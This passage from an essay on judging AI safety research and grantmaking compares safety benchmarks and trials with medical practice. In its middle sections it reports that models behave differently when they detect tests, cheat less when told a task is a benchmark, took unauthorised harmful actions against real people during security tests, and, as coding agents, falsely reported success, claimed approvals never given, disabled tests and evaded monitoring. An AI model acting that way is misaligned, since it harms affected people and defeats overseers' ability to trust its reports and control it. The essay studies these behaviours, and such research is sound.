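where each z is the model's score on one test after rescaling, and each w is the weight of that test. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. A model that was good at one test was usually good at the others.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. When no models tie, the formula for this rank correlation is

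r = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [m(m² − 1)]

where d is the gap between a model's two ranks and m is the number of models. A result of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues adjusted every safety score so that a higher number meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
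| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that users have written | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
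| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, MT-Bench was as good a test of general ability as the tests designed for it, although researchers had been using it to measure alignment. Ren and colleagues found this kind of overlap in about half of the safety benchmarks they examined. Their figures are approximate because they had so few models. A rough 95% interval for the MT-Bench correlation runs from 57% to 90%, and it should probably be wider because several of the models came from the same families.

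The choice of formula can determine whether a benchmark has this problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards a model for being right. Another measure, which does not reward accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1%. A team trying to improve the Brier score could therefore meet its target by waiting for a more accurate model.

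A safety property can be valuable even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues question whether such a property needs safety researchers, since companies will probably improve it anyway as they build more capable models. That is a good reason for a donor to fund something else, unless the harm is likely to arrive before the improvement does. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good, because one that produced random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

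Medicine has a similar problem, because tuberculosis falls as people become richer and better fed. Trials deal with it by using a control group, and AI researchers can do much the same by testing one model with and without the new safety method. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such a convention. They say that researchers have often dropped these controls in later work, and that companies have reported scores in ways the benchmark's creators warned against. They add that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. A programme director is better placed than the field as a whole to get the comparison done, because the contract can require it. Requiring such comparisons is one part of the health model that would help AI safety funders directly.

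The correlations are out of date, since the models in the study were from 2024 or earlier. More recent benchmarks often have other weaknesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% test only for risks their designers already knew about, usually with fixed requests. Another 33 search for new examples of familiar risks, and only two look for unforeseen problems. This is worrying because the field's main concern is harm that has not happened yet.

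The review also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on a pass rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their scale. A safety benchmark may count a rude joke and instructions for a poison as one failure each, whereas every case counted in a vaccine trial is a case of the same disease. People also disagree about which harms a benchmark should cover.

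Pass rates also don't account for how often a situation comes up. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests related to self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful content. Although these refusal rates are similar, the estimated exposure is about one query in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hateful content. Exposure is closer to what a health official would want to know, but it still doesn't measure what happens to the person who reads the answer.

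### Models that recognise a test

Blinding in the M72 trial hides who received the vaccine, but participants still know they are in a trial. That matters little, because being observed does not change how the bacteria grow. An AI model, by contrast, can often detect from its instructions and surroundings that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will make it look safer than it is.

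By late 2026 this had become normal for the most capable models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. A model that considers the question may not believe that it is in a test, and even if it does, it may not act differently.

Anthropic's own measure comes closer to the effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that investigators examined the model's internal workings during simulated conversations and tasks, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a real choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and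 32% for three earlier Anthropic models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed in those cases. The criticism is fair, because the figure could be 43% whether nearly half of the results were misleading or the model only became slightly more polite.

Researchers can't solve the problem by discarding every transcript in which a model mentions a test, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

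One way to estimate the effect is to tell a model that it is in a test and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tried this on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and used a single task. But it shows how a safety score could improve from one model to the next partly because the newer model is better at recognising tests.

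Models can also behave worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Its results improved when the stated purpose was right and got worse when it was wrong. Some of the models may therefore have failed because they misunderstood what the testers wanted.

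The error in an AI safety test can apparently be large for one model and small for the next, and it can make a model look either better or worse than it is. This makes it hard to correct the scores the way medical researchers correct a surrogate. The best available remedy is probably to track the gap between tests and real use, as OpenAI has started to do, but that requires records of real use, which belong to the companies.

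It is also hard to tell why a result improved. After Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in one of AISI's tests, newer models did better when researchers tested them in similar situations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. A director whose team had developed the new training method would need to know which explanation was right before deciding whether to renew the team's contract.

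Evaluation awareness also weakens the statistical evidence from tests. Kaur points out that a model might choose a single strategy as soon as it infers that it is being tested, and then use it throughout. Its answers would all depend on that one inference, so testers would learn very little from adding more requests.

The nearest thing to blinding would be a test that a model cannot distinguish from real work. Researchers can get close for everyday tasks, for example by using requests that resemble what customers send. This is much harder for dangerous actions because a fully realistic test would need real victims. Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt one of its own security incidents as a simulation. Two newer models still took harmful actions at a worrying rate, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic was cautious about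 what the result implied for real situations.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating such failures as important evidence anyway. In the researchers' experiments for AISI, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model's claim that a situation isn't real is therefore a weak reason to discount its behaviour.

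If that advice is right, failing a staged test is more informative than passing one. A programme director could reasonably stop a project whose method fails even in an obvious test, but declaring a method successful because it passed would be much riskier.

### Harms that researchers can already count

The best reply to this argument is that AI systems have begun to cause observable harm. In 2026 several organisations found that AI agents had broken into real computer systems, or acted against real people, during security tests that were meant to be contained. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's own case as one of several across the sector. People can agree that these outcomes were bad without a theory of alignment, which makes them much closer to a clinical endpoint than a benchmark score is.

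Some of the reports even give the total number of test runs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs (21%). The 95% interval is roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent.

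These two rates differ by a factor of almost 10,000, which shows how much a rate depends on the choice of denominator. AISI was testing one model and had deliberately given it internet access, while Anthropic's total covered several models and any run in which access was possible. The numerator also depends on how incidents are counted. Anthropic counted four separate runs against the same target as one incident, so it could have reported six events instead of three. The M72 investigators had to settle such questions before they enrolled anyone.

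Even so, the incidents are a rare chance to check the surrogates against a real outcome, and the surrogates did badly. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, and in one of them Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. That result is consistent with the incidents, but Anthropic designed the test after they happened, so it hasn't yet predicted anything.

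Lesser misbehaviour happens often enough in ordinary use to be counted. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading monitoring each appeared in around 2% of sessions. Some agents claimed an approval they had never received, or disabled a test without saying so after reasoning that they shouldn't.

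A programme could set a goal much like one of Wellcome Leap's, such as halving the rate of severe false reports from 2% to 1%. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, it would need about 2,300 sessions each with and without the new method to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Zhang's study was larger. False reports also matter in themselves, because someone who relies on one may ship broken software.

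Incident counts are less reliable for severe harms. After its own incident, AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Such measures should reduce break-ins even if the models' behaviour stays the same, so a director couldn't credit the fall to better training. The counts also depend on finding the incidents. Anthropic's first search missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth case, though a later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Incidents may also become harder to find. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

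It is also unknown whether fewer small incidents would mean a lower risk of a large one. In the four cases it investigated, Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. Many of the disasters donors worry about would involve at least one of these. The break-ins are real outcomes for a programme that aims to prevent them, but only another surrogate, though a better one than most, for a programme that aims to prevent a catastrophe.

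Randomised trials of AI's effect on people bring the field closest to medical practice. Researchers give only some participants access to an AI system and compare their results with everyone else's. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such studies, which can measure people's performance, behaviour or wellbeing. A trial can show, for example, whether beginners complete more steps of a difficult laboratory task with a model's help. Because these trials measure people, a model's general ability doesn't distort the results in the same way it distorts many benchmarks. If a more capable model helps beginners more, the trial should detect that.

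The guidelines also describe problems that vaccine trials seldom face. People in the control group may use AI without permission, and a company may update its model during the trial. Participants can usually tell whether they have an AI assistant, so blinding them is difficult. The guidelines recommend a statistical threshold of 0.005 for new claims instead of the usual 0.05, which would require about 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect. A programme with $50 million could afford these larger trials for many questions.

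Such trials suit some safety goals much better than others. A trial on wellbeing or work can measure the outcome itself, but one on biological weapons has to use a harmless substitute task, since no ethics committee would let volunteers make a real weapon. The result carries over only if the substitute is close enough to the dangerous task. These trials also test what people do with a model that helps them, so they would reveal little about a model that pursued its own aims.

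## Who decides that an AI safety grant has succeeded

Even with a perfect measure of risk, AI safety donors would disagree about which grants had succeeded, because they want different things. If researchers could calculate exactly how much a project had lowered the chance of an engineered pandemic, a donor who worries mainly about biased or inaccurate AI systems would still have preferred to spend the money on something else. Medicine has solved much of this problem by letting institutions outside the project decide whether it succeeded.

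### Regulators as judges of success

When the M72 trial ends, organisations other than the Gates Foundation and Wellcome will decide whether the vaccine is good enough to use. Gates MRI plans to send the results to drug regulators, which can refuse to allow the vaccine's sale. In the United States, the regulator's own statisticians usually re-analyse a company's raw data instead of relying on its summary. The World Health Organization's advisers recommend who should receive a vaccine, and its separate prequalification process checks that the product is safe, effective and well made. UNICEF and Gavi, which buy vaccines for many poorer countries, generally require prequalification before they pay.

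People who distrust a developer can still trust this verdict, because the regulator has seen the data and doesn't own the product. The verdict also saves others work, since a health ministry in Malawi, for example, doesn't have to decide for itself whether 41 cases out of 110 is few enough. When India's regulator refused to register VPM1002, Indian clinics couldn't use it as a tuberculosis vaccine, whatever its investigators thought of the results in children.

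The agreement has limits, as the case of aducanumab showed. Biogen tested this Alzheimer's drug in two large trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis suggested that they would fail. A later analysis of more data found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined about 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Of the eleven who voted, ten said no and one was uncertain.

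The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, on different grounds. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency accepted this as a surrogate endpoint under accelerated approval. It had not asked its advisers whether it should, and three of them resigned. Some large American hospitals refused to give the drug, and the European regulator's expert committee recommended against it. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, agreed to pay only for patients in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

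Doctors and buyers can therefore reject an official verdict. But both sides in this dispute wanted to slow patients' decline, used the same scale to rate it, and agreed on what kind of trial would produce better evidence. When a similar drug, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people, the FDA gave it full approval and Medicare widened its coverage. Doctors still argue about whether so small a benefit justifies the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain, and more data will not settle this because it is partly a question of values.

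### What AI safety donors disagree about

No institution gives this kind of verdict on AI safety work. AISI tests frontier models, but it doesn't certify that a new training method or a policy campaign has made the world safer. Such certification would first require a standard. Schmidt Sciences wrote in 2024 that researchers hadn't agreed on which safety properties they would want to prove about large language models. It added that nobody had found a clear way to know whether such a model was safe, and that developers set their thresholds for dangerous abilities by intuition.

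Schmidt Sciences' draft agenda also shows how much two funders can differ when both say they fund AI safety. The agenda covered tests of accuracy, hate speech, deception and privacy, but left out catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and hacking. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists among its successes two benchmarks that would not have fitted that agenda: Cybench, which measures hacking ability, and LAB-Bench, which testers use to look for biological risks before a model's release.

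*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic study of these donors by Campos and Schiff, describes a wider split between AI safety and AI ethics. Many people in AI ethics think that fears of catastrophe are overblown and distract from problems that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Many in AI safety think that a catastrophe would be so much worse that preventing one should come first. The two communities have quarrelled even when they wanted similar things. Timnit Gebru, a leading ethics researcher, set out to start a "Slow AI" movement, but in 2023 she criticised a safety group's call to pause AI development because it put so much weight on human extinction.

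Donors who agree about the harm may still disagree about the remedy. Campos and Schiff write that the founders of the field treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem for researchers, whereas campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented those issues as social problems from early on. Some donors now expect language models to do much of the safety research, so they are fairly happy to work with the companies that build them. Others think the problem is much harder and want governments to halt AI development until someone solves it. A donor who wants a halt will probably see a better training method as a small gain at best.

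Funders also change their minds about what works. Coefficient Giving admitted in 2025 that it had been slow to act on its view that technical safety research was becoming more valuable, and said it was now catching up. It was glad that a smaller fund had been paying for such work in the meantime. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations to study AI risk, makes a more serious charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He believes that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, misjudged how soon powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and that these mistakes determined what it funded. He posted the claim so that readers could try to refute it.

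The most awkward disagreement is about whether some safety projects do harm. A method that makes models more reliable also makes them more useful, and a course that trains safety researchers also trains people who could build more powerful models. Campos and Schiff report that people in the field call these effects "capabilities externalities". The concern is that faster progress leaves less time to deal with the risks. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs an influential online forum for AI safety, closed one of its main programmes because it seriously doubted that the programme had done more good than harm. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that caused a political backlash, or poor research that discredited a promising idea.

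Medical treatments can do harm too, but a trial can usually reveal it by comparing two groups, as CAST did with the heart drugs. AI safety donors have no second group to compare with, and they disagree about whether an effect is good or bad, as well as how large it is.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The field's best-known argument of this kind concerns a grant that Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended when OpenAI was a small nonprofit. The grant gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, far more than Open Philanthropy had given any other group working on AI risk. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on anything the money would buy. It expected OpenAI to be extraordinarily important if powerful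 AI arrived within about 20 years, and it wanted some early influence there.

Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would judge the result by whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups, and how far the two organisations agreed about the risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

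These are sensible questions, but Open Philanthropy was in a poor position to answer them impartially. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were among its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. A drug regulator would not let an official with such ties review an application. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing these ties, and the field was so small that it would have struggled to find experts with no connection to OpenAI.

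OpenAI easily met one of the criteria, because it later released ChatGPT and is still among the leading companies. The grant's critics regard that success as the harm. According to Campos and Schiff, these critics argue that the money helped OpenAI speed up AI development as a whole. The grant's defenders reply that it made little difference to progress, because OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money from someone else, or raised it slightly earlier. They add that the grant gave a safety funder a say in the company.

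The financial evidence doesn't settle the argument. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its total spending, so $10 million a year would have covered roughly a third of its costs. But its backers had announced $1 billion in commitments at its founding, so it probably had other sources of money. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant wrote that OpenAI had invited Open Philanthropy to take part, rather than selling a board seat because it needed cash. They conceded that it is hard to show how much influence any one board member has.

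In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky said it was highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He agreed that faster AI progress was bad, all else equal, but he thought OpenAI had set some useful precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, whose members then included a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days with a largely new board. A critic can say that the influence proved worthless when someone tried to use it, while a defender can reply that a share in the power to dismiss Altman was worth $30 million and that the board used it badly.

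A little arithmetic shows why the two sides may never agree. Let s be the percentage by which the grant sped up AI development, and i the percentage by which it increased OpenAI's attention to safety. Let H be the harm from each 1% of extra speed, and B the benefit from each 1% of extra attention. The grant did more good than harm if

B × i > H × s

If i was 5%, someone who thinks that s was 0.001% should approve of the grant unless H is more than 5,000 times B, while someone who thinks that s was 0.1% should approve only if H is less than 50 times B. If they agree that H is about 500 times B, they will reach opposite verdicts only because they guessed differently about s. Neither can check their guess, because nobody can rerun the history of AI without the grant. The value of s should also include the work of any engineers who joined OpenAI because a safety funder had endorsed it, which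 could easily matter more than the money.

### The feedback argument

Jason Green-Lowe argues that AI safety funders have had little chance to become good at judging grants, because they rarely find out which ones worked. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for binding safety laws. In 2025, after the field's main funders declined to support it, the centre ran out of money and stopped operating. He made the argument in a series of essays around that time, so he had a strong personal interest in the question.

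He compares funding AI governance, meaning research and advocacy on how society should control AI, with funding malaria programmes. A foundation that funds several malaria programmes can track infection rates in the places they serve. Over the years it learns which grants worked, and so which ways of choosing grants work. Funders of AI governance can't learn this way. Either AI causes a catastrophe or it doesn't, and they may find out only when it is too late to change anything. Until then, they can see that a grantee published a paper and that other researchers liked it, which is weak evidence that the work made anyone safer.

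Green-Lowe adds that the funders' staff had few chances to learn grantmaking elsewhere. He looked up the AI safety grantmakers at five large funders and found nobody who seemed to have made grants outside effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He therefore wants funders to adopt the written scoring criteria that many public agencies and foundations use.

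He had used such criteria during five years of running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for raising their incomes. When results couldn't be counted, independent judges scored detailed descriptions of good work, and the organisers averaged the judges' marks and published the totals. For political advocacy, he suggests counting meetings with politicians, edits to bills, endorsements in official press releases and favourable coverage in the mainstream media. Grantmakers could overrule the total but would have to explain why.

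One grantmaker objected that advocates would schedule many pointless meetings to raise their scores. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings. He pointed out that restaurants know in advance what food inspectors check, and that this mostly leads to cleaner kitchens.

The contrast with malaria is slightly overstated. Cases rise and fall with the rains, so a funder who watched only the local rate might credit its bed nets with a drop caused by a dry year. Health funders can trust bed nets because researchers tested them in randomised trials. Green-Lowe has also since softened his claim, saying that funders can assess AI governance grants but have to make a more deliberate effort.

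Success in AI safety is still hard to measure, as Campos and Schiff also point out. Environmental groups can measure carbon dioxide emissions, water quality or wildlife diversity, but if an AI catastrophe never happens, donors will struggle to say which project prevented it, or whether any did. Many donors also want to know what would have happened without the grant. If ten other teams are pursuing the same idea, one of them might soon have found the same result anyway.

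Donors therefore use indirect indicators, and Campos and Schiff observe that these often depend on a donor's theory of how the risks will develop. That is a problem for scoring criteria. In under two years, the Center for AI Policy had 406 meetings with congressional offices and 46 appearances in the mainstream media. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, but none of the bills became law. The Center would score well on the measures its director proposes, but a donor who thinks Congress will not act in time, or that safety depends mainly on technical research, would choose other measures and give it a low score.

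### What grantmakers say in reply

Grantmakers say that their judgement is better informed than an outsider might think. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) says he spent much of his two and a half years at Coefficient Giving learning who was working on what, so that he could tell whether a proposal filled a gap and whether its team could carry it out. He could also change a proposal before approving it, for example by making the second half of the money depend on milestones. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers know that applicants may exaggerate, so they also talk to former colleagues and neutral experts. They use rough calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill is likely to pass.

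Some funders have tried to be more systematic. Evaluators at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants, score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approves it if the average is high enough. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* describes how one evaluator compares each proposal with a "breakeven" grant, one that is only just worth making. If a proposal costs four times as much, the evaluator asks whether four breakeven grants would do more good. This helps one person stay consistent, but a second evaluator may have a different breakeven grant in mind.

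A manager at the same fund suggested to Green-Lowe that funders could compare projects in "micro-dooms", where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would count as 100 micro-dooms. The manager later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guess. Funders would still have disagreed if they had used a common unit, because their estimates would have come from the same conflicting theories about what reduces risk.

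Funders also point to successes, the clearest of which is probably MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Hazell quotes Alexander Berger as saying that Coefficient Giving first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project for some students. Its first cohort had five fellows. The programme now takes around 100 at a time, admits 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. An 80,000 Hours article by a former employee of Coefficient Giving also lists as successes METR's widely cited graph of how long a task AI systems can complete, and the campaign against a ban on state AI laws.

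These are real achievements, and a funder with none like them after ten years would have reason to worry. But most of them show only that people used or joined something, not how much safer anyone became. The campaign has a clearer result than most, because the US Senate struck out such a ban in July 2025. But the vote was 99 to 1, and with so many opponents of the ban, it is hard to say how much any one group contributed.

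The figure for MATS alumni has a similar weakness. People who get into such a selective programme are talented and already keen on the subject, so many of them might have found jobs in the field anyway. MATS could test this by following the applicants who narrowly missed a place. There should be plenty of them, since its current admission rates imply between 1,400 and 2,500 applicants for a cohort of 100. Even if the comparison favoured MATS, some alumni work at AI companies, and a donor who thinks those companies are the main danger might consider their careers harmful.

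Funders also choose their examples after they know how the grants turned out. If 2% of small early grants led to well-known organisations, a funder that had made 500 of them would have ten successes to describe, whether or not its staff had any skill. Readers need to know about the failures too. Manifund gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to distribute, and its *Reviewing AI safety regranting* is more useful because it covers grants that were poor fits as well as those Manifund thinks were great.

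Outsiders can't easily check the larger funders' records. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe, and suggests that anyone considering the career ask grantmakers privately for more evidence. Several of Coefficient Giving's staff have published essays on their strategy this year, so a speaker in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* was exaggerating when they complained that the staff had completely stopped publishing their ideas. But those essays rarely explain why a particular grant failed.

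The best evidence that a grant has succeeded comes from people outside the funder who had to make a real choice. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI turned to Redwood Research as one of two main outside organisations. Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood to get started. OpenAI had its own safety staff and could have called on others, so its choice is some evidence of the quality of Redwood's work. The choice was a little like a hospital's decision to use a new drug, except that no regulator had checked Redwood's work first.

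### Whether written criteria would help

Written criteria cannot settle a dispute about what matters, because someone has to choose the weights. A typical scoring system multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Suppose two donors agree on every score out of 10 for an advocacy group and a research group. They differ only in the weights.

| Criterion | Advocacy group's score | Research group's score | Weight for a donor who favours policy | Weight for a donor who favours research |
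|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on laws | 8 | 3 | 50% | 20% |
| Quality of research | 3 | 9 | 25% | 60% |
| Low risk of speeding up AI | 9 | 5 | 25% | 20% |

The donor who favours policy gives the advocacy group 7.0 and the research group 5.0, while the donor who favours research gives the advocacy group 5.2 and the research group 7.0. Real donors would probably disagree about the scores as well, particularly for the risk of speeding up AI. The OpenAI grant had written criteria from the start, and people still disagree about whether it met the most important one.

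Yet the criteria would be useful to applicants even if every funder chose different ones. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations for its governance grants, such as an applicant's track record and strategic judgement, but it gave no weights and said it judged applications as a whole. Green-Lowe says if he had known in 2023 what his donors expected, he might have told them he couldn't achieve it on the budget they were offering. That would have saved about $2 million. A funder can prevent that kind of waste by stating its own goals clearly.

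Criteria take time to write and apply, though. He estimates that a funder giving $100 million a year could pay for the work with about half of one percent of its grants. But grantmakers are scarcer than money, and Hazell roughly estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time. It is probably worth their time to write a short list of criteria for large grants, but not a five-page scoring guide for every small one.

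Forecasts would give funders some of the feedback they lack. Longview says it includes numerical predictions when it recommends a grant to donors. A grantmaker might record a 70% chance that two AI companies will adopt a method within two years. Supporters and critics could both check whether that happened, even if they disagreed about whether it was good. After 50 such forecasts, the funder could see whether events it had called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. It would learn how well its staff judge people and projects, though it still wouldn't know whether adoption had reduced the risk. The forecasts for failed grants would also stay on the record, which would make it harder to cite only the successes afterwards.

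A directed programme needs less agreement than the field as a whole. Its teams accept the goal when they sign their contracts, so the director can stop a team that misses a target even if other donors think the target is the wrong one. But a director who declares a safety method successful still has to persuade AI companies to use it, whereas health ministries and buyers already have a reason to accept a vaccine when a regulator approves it. Some other donors may also think the safety method will only help AI companies move faster.

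## What happens to a multi-year programme when AI advances faster than planned

A programme director who has chosen a goal and a way to judge it still has to guess what AI will be like when the contracts end. If a measure of capability doubles every d months, then over a programme of T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T ÷ d)

Something that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 35 in three years. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 512.

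| Length of plan | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 years | 35 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 4 years | 116 | 4,096 | 10,300 |

A small error in the expected doubling time grows into a large one over a multi-year plan. If a director expected a doubling time of seven months and it turned out to be four, models would score almost 15 times higher on the measure after three years than the director had planned for.

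The same arithmetic gives the useful life of a technical lead. Suppose a funded team builds a specialised system that beats the best general models by a factor of k. If the team then stops improving it, the general models catch up after

d × log₂ k

months. An eightfold lead lasts 21 months if d is seven and a year if d is four. A team that needs two years to build its system has a harder problem, because at a four-month doubling time it must reach 64 times the starting level just to draw even with models that the companies will have released anyway.

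### METR's time horizon

These doubling times come from METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

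METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ]

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. If b were 1, the model would have an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20% chance on tasks four times as long.

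The curve doesn't show how much a model's results vary between tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete as measured by how long they take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks in January and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measure again in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's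 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The estimates depend on which tasks METR includes. For models since 2023, its older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days instead of 131. Over three years, a 165-day doubling time means growth of about 100-fold, and a 131-day doubling time means about 330-fold. The data are weakest for long tasks. In January METR had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them, and the times for the rest were estimates.

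Outside checks suggest that the growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But even a 10% change in the doubling time matters to a director, because shortening it from four months to 3.6 would make horizons grow 1,024-fold over three years instead of 512-fold.

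### What the time horizon leaves out

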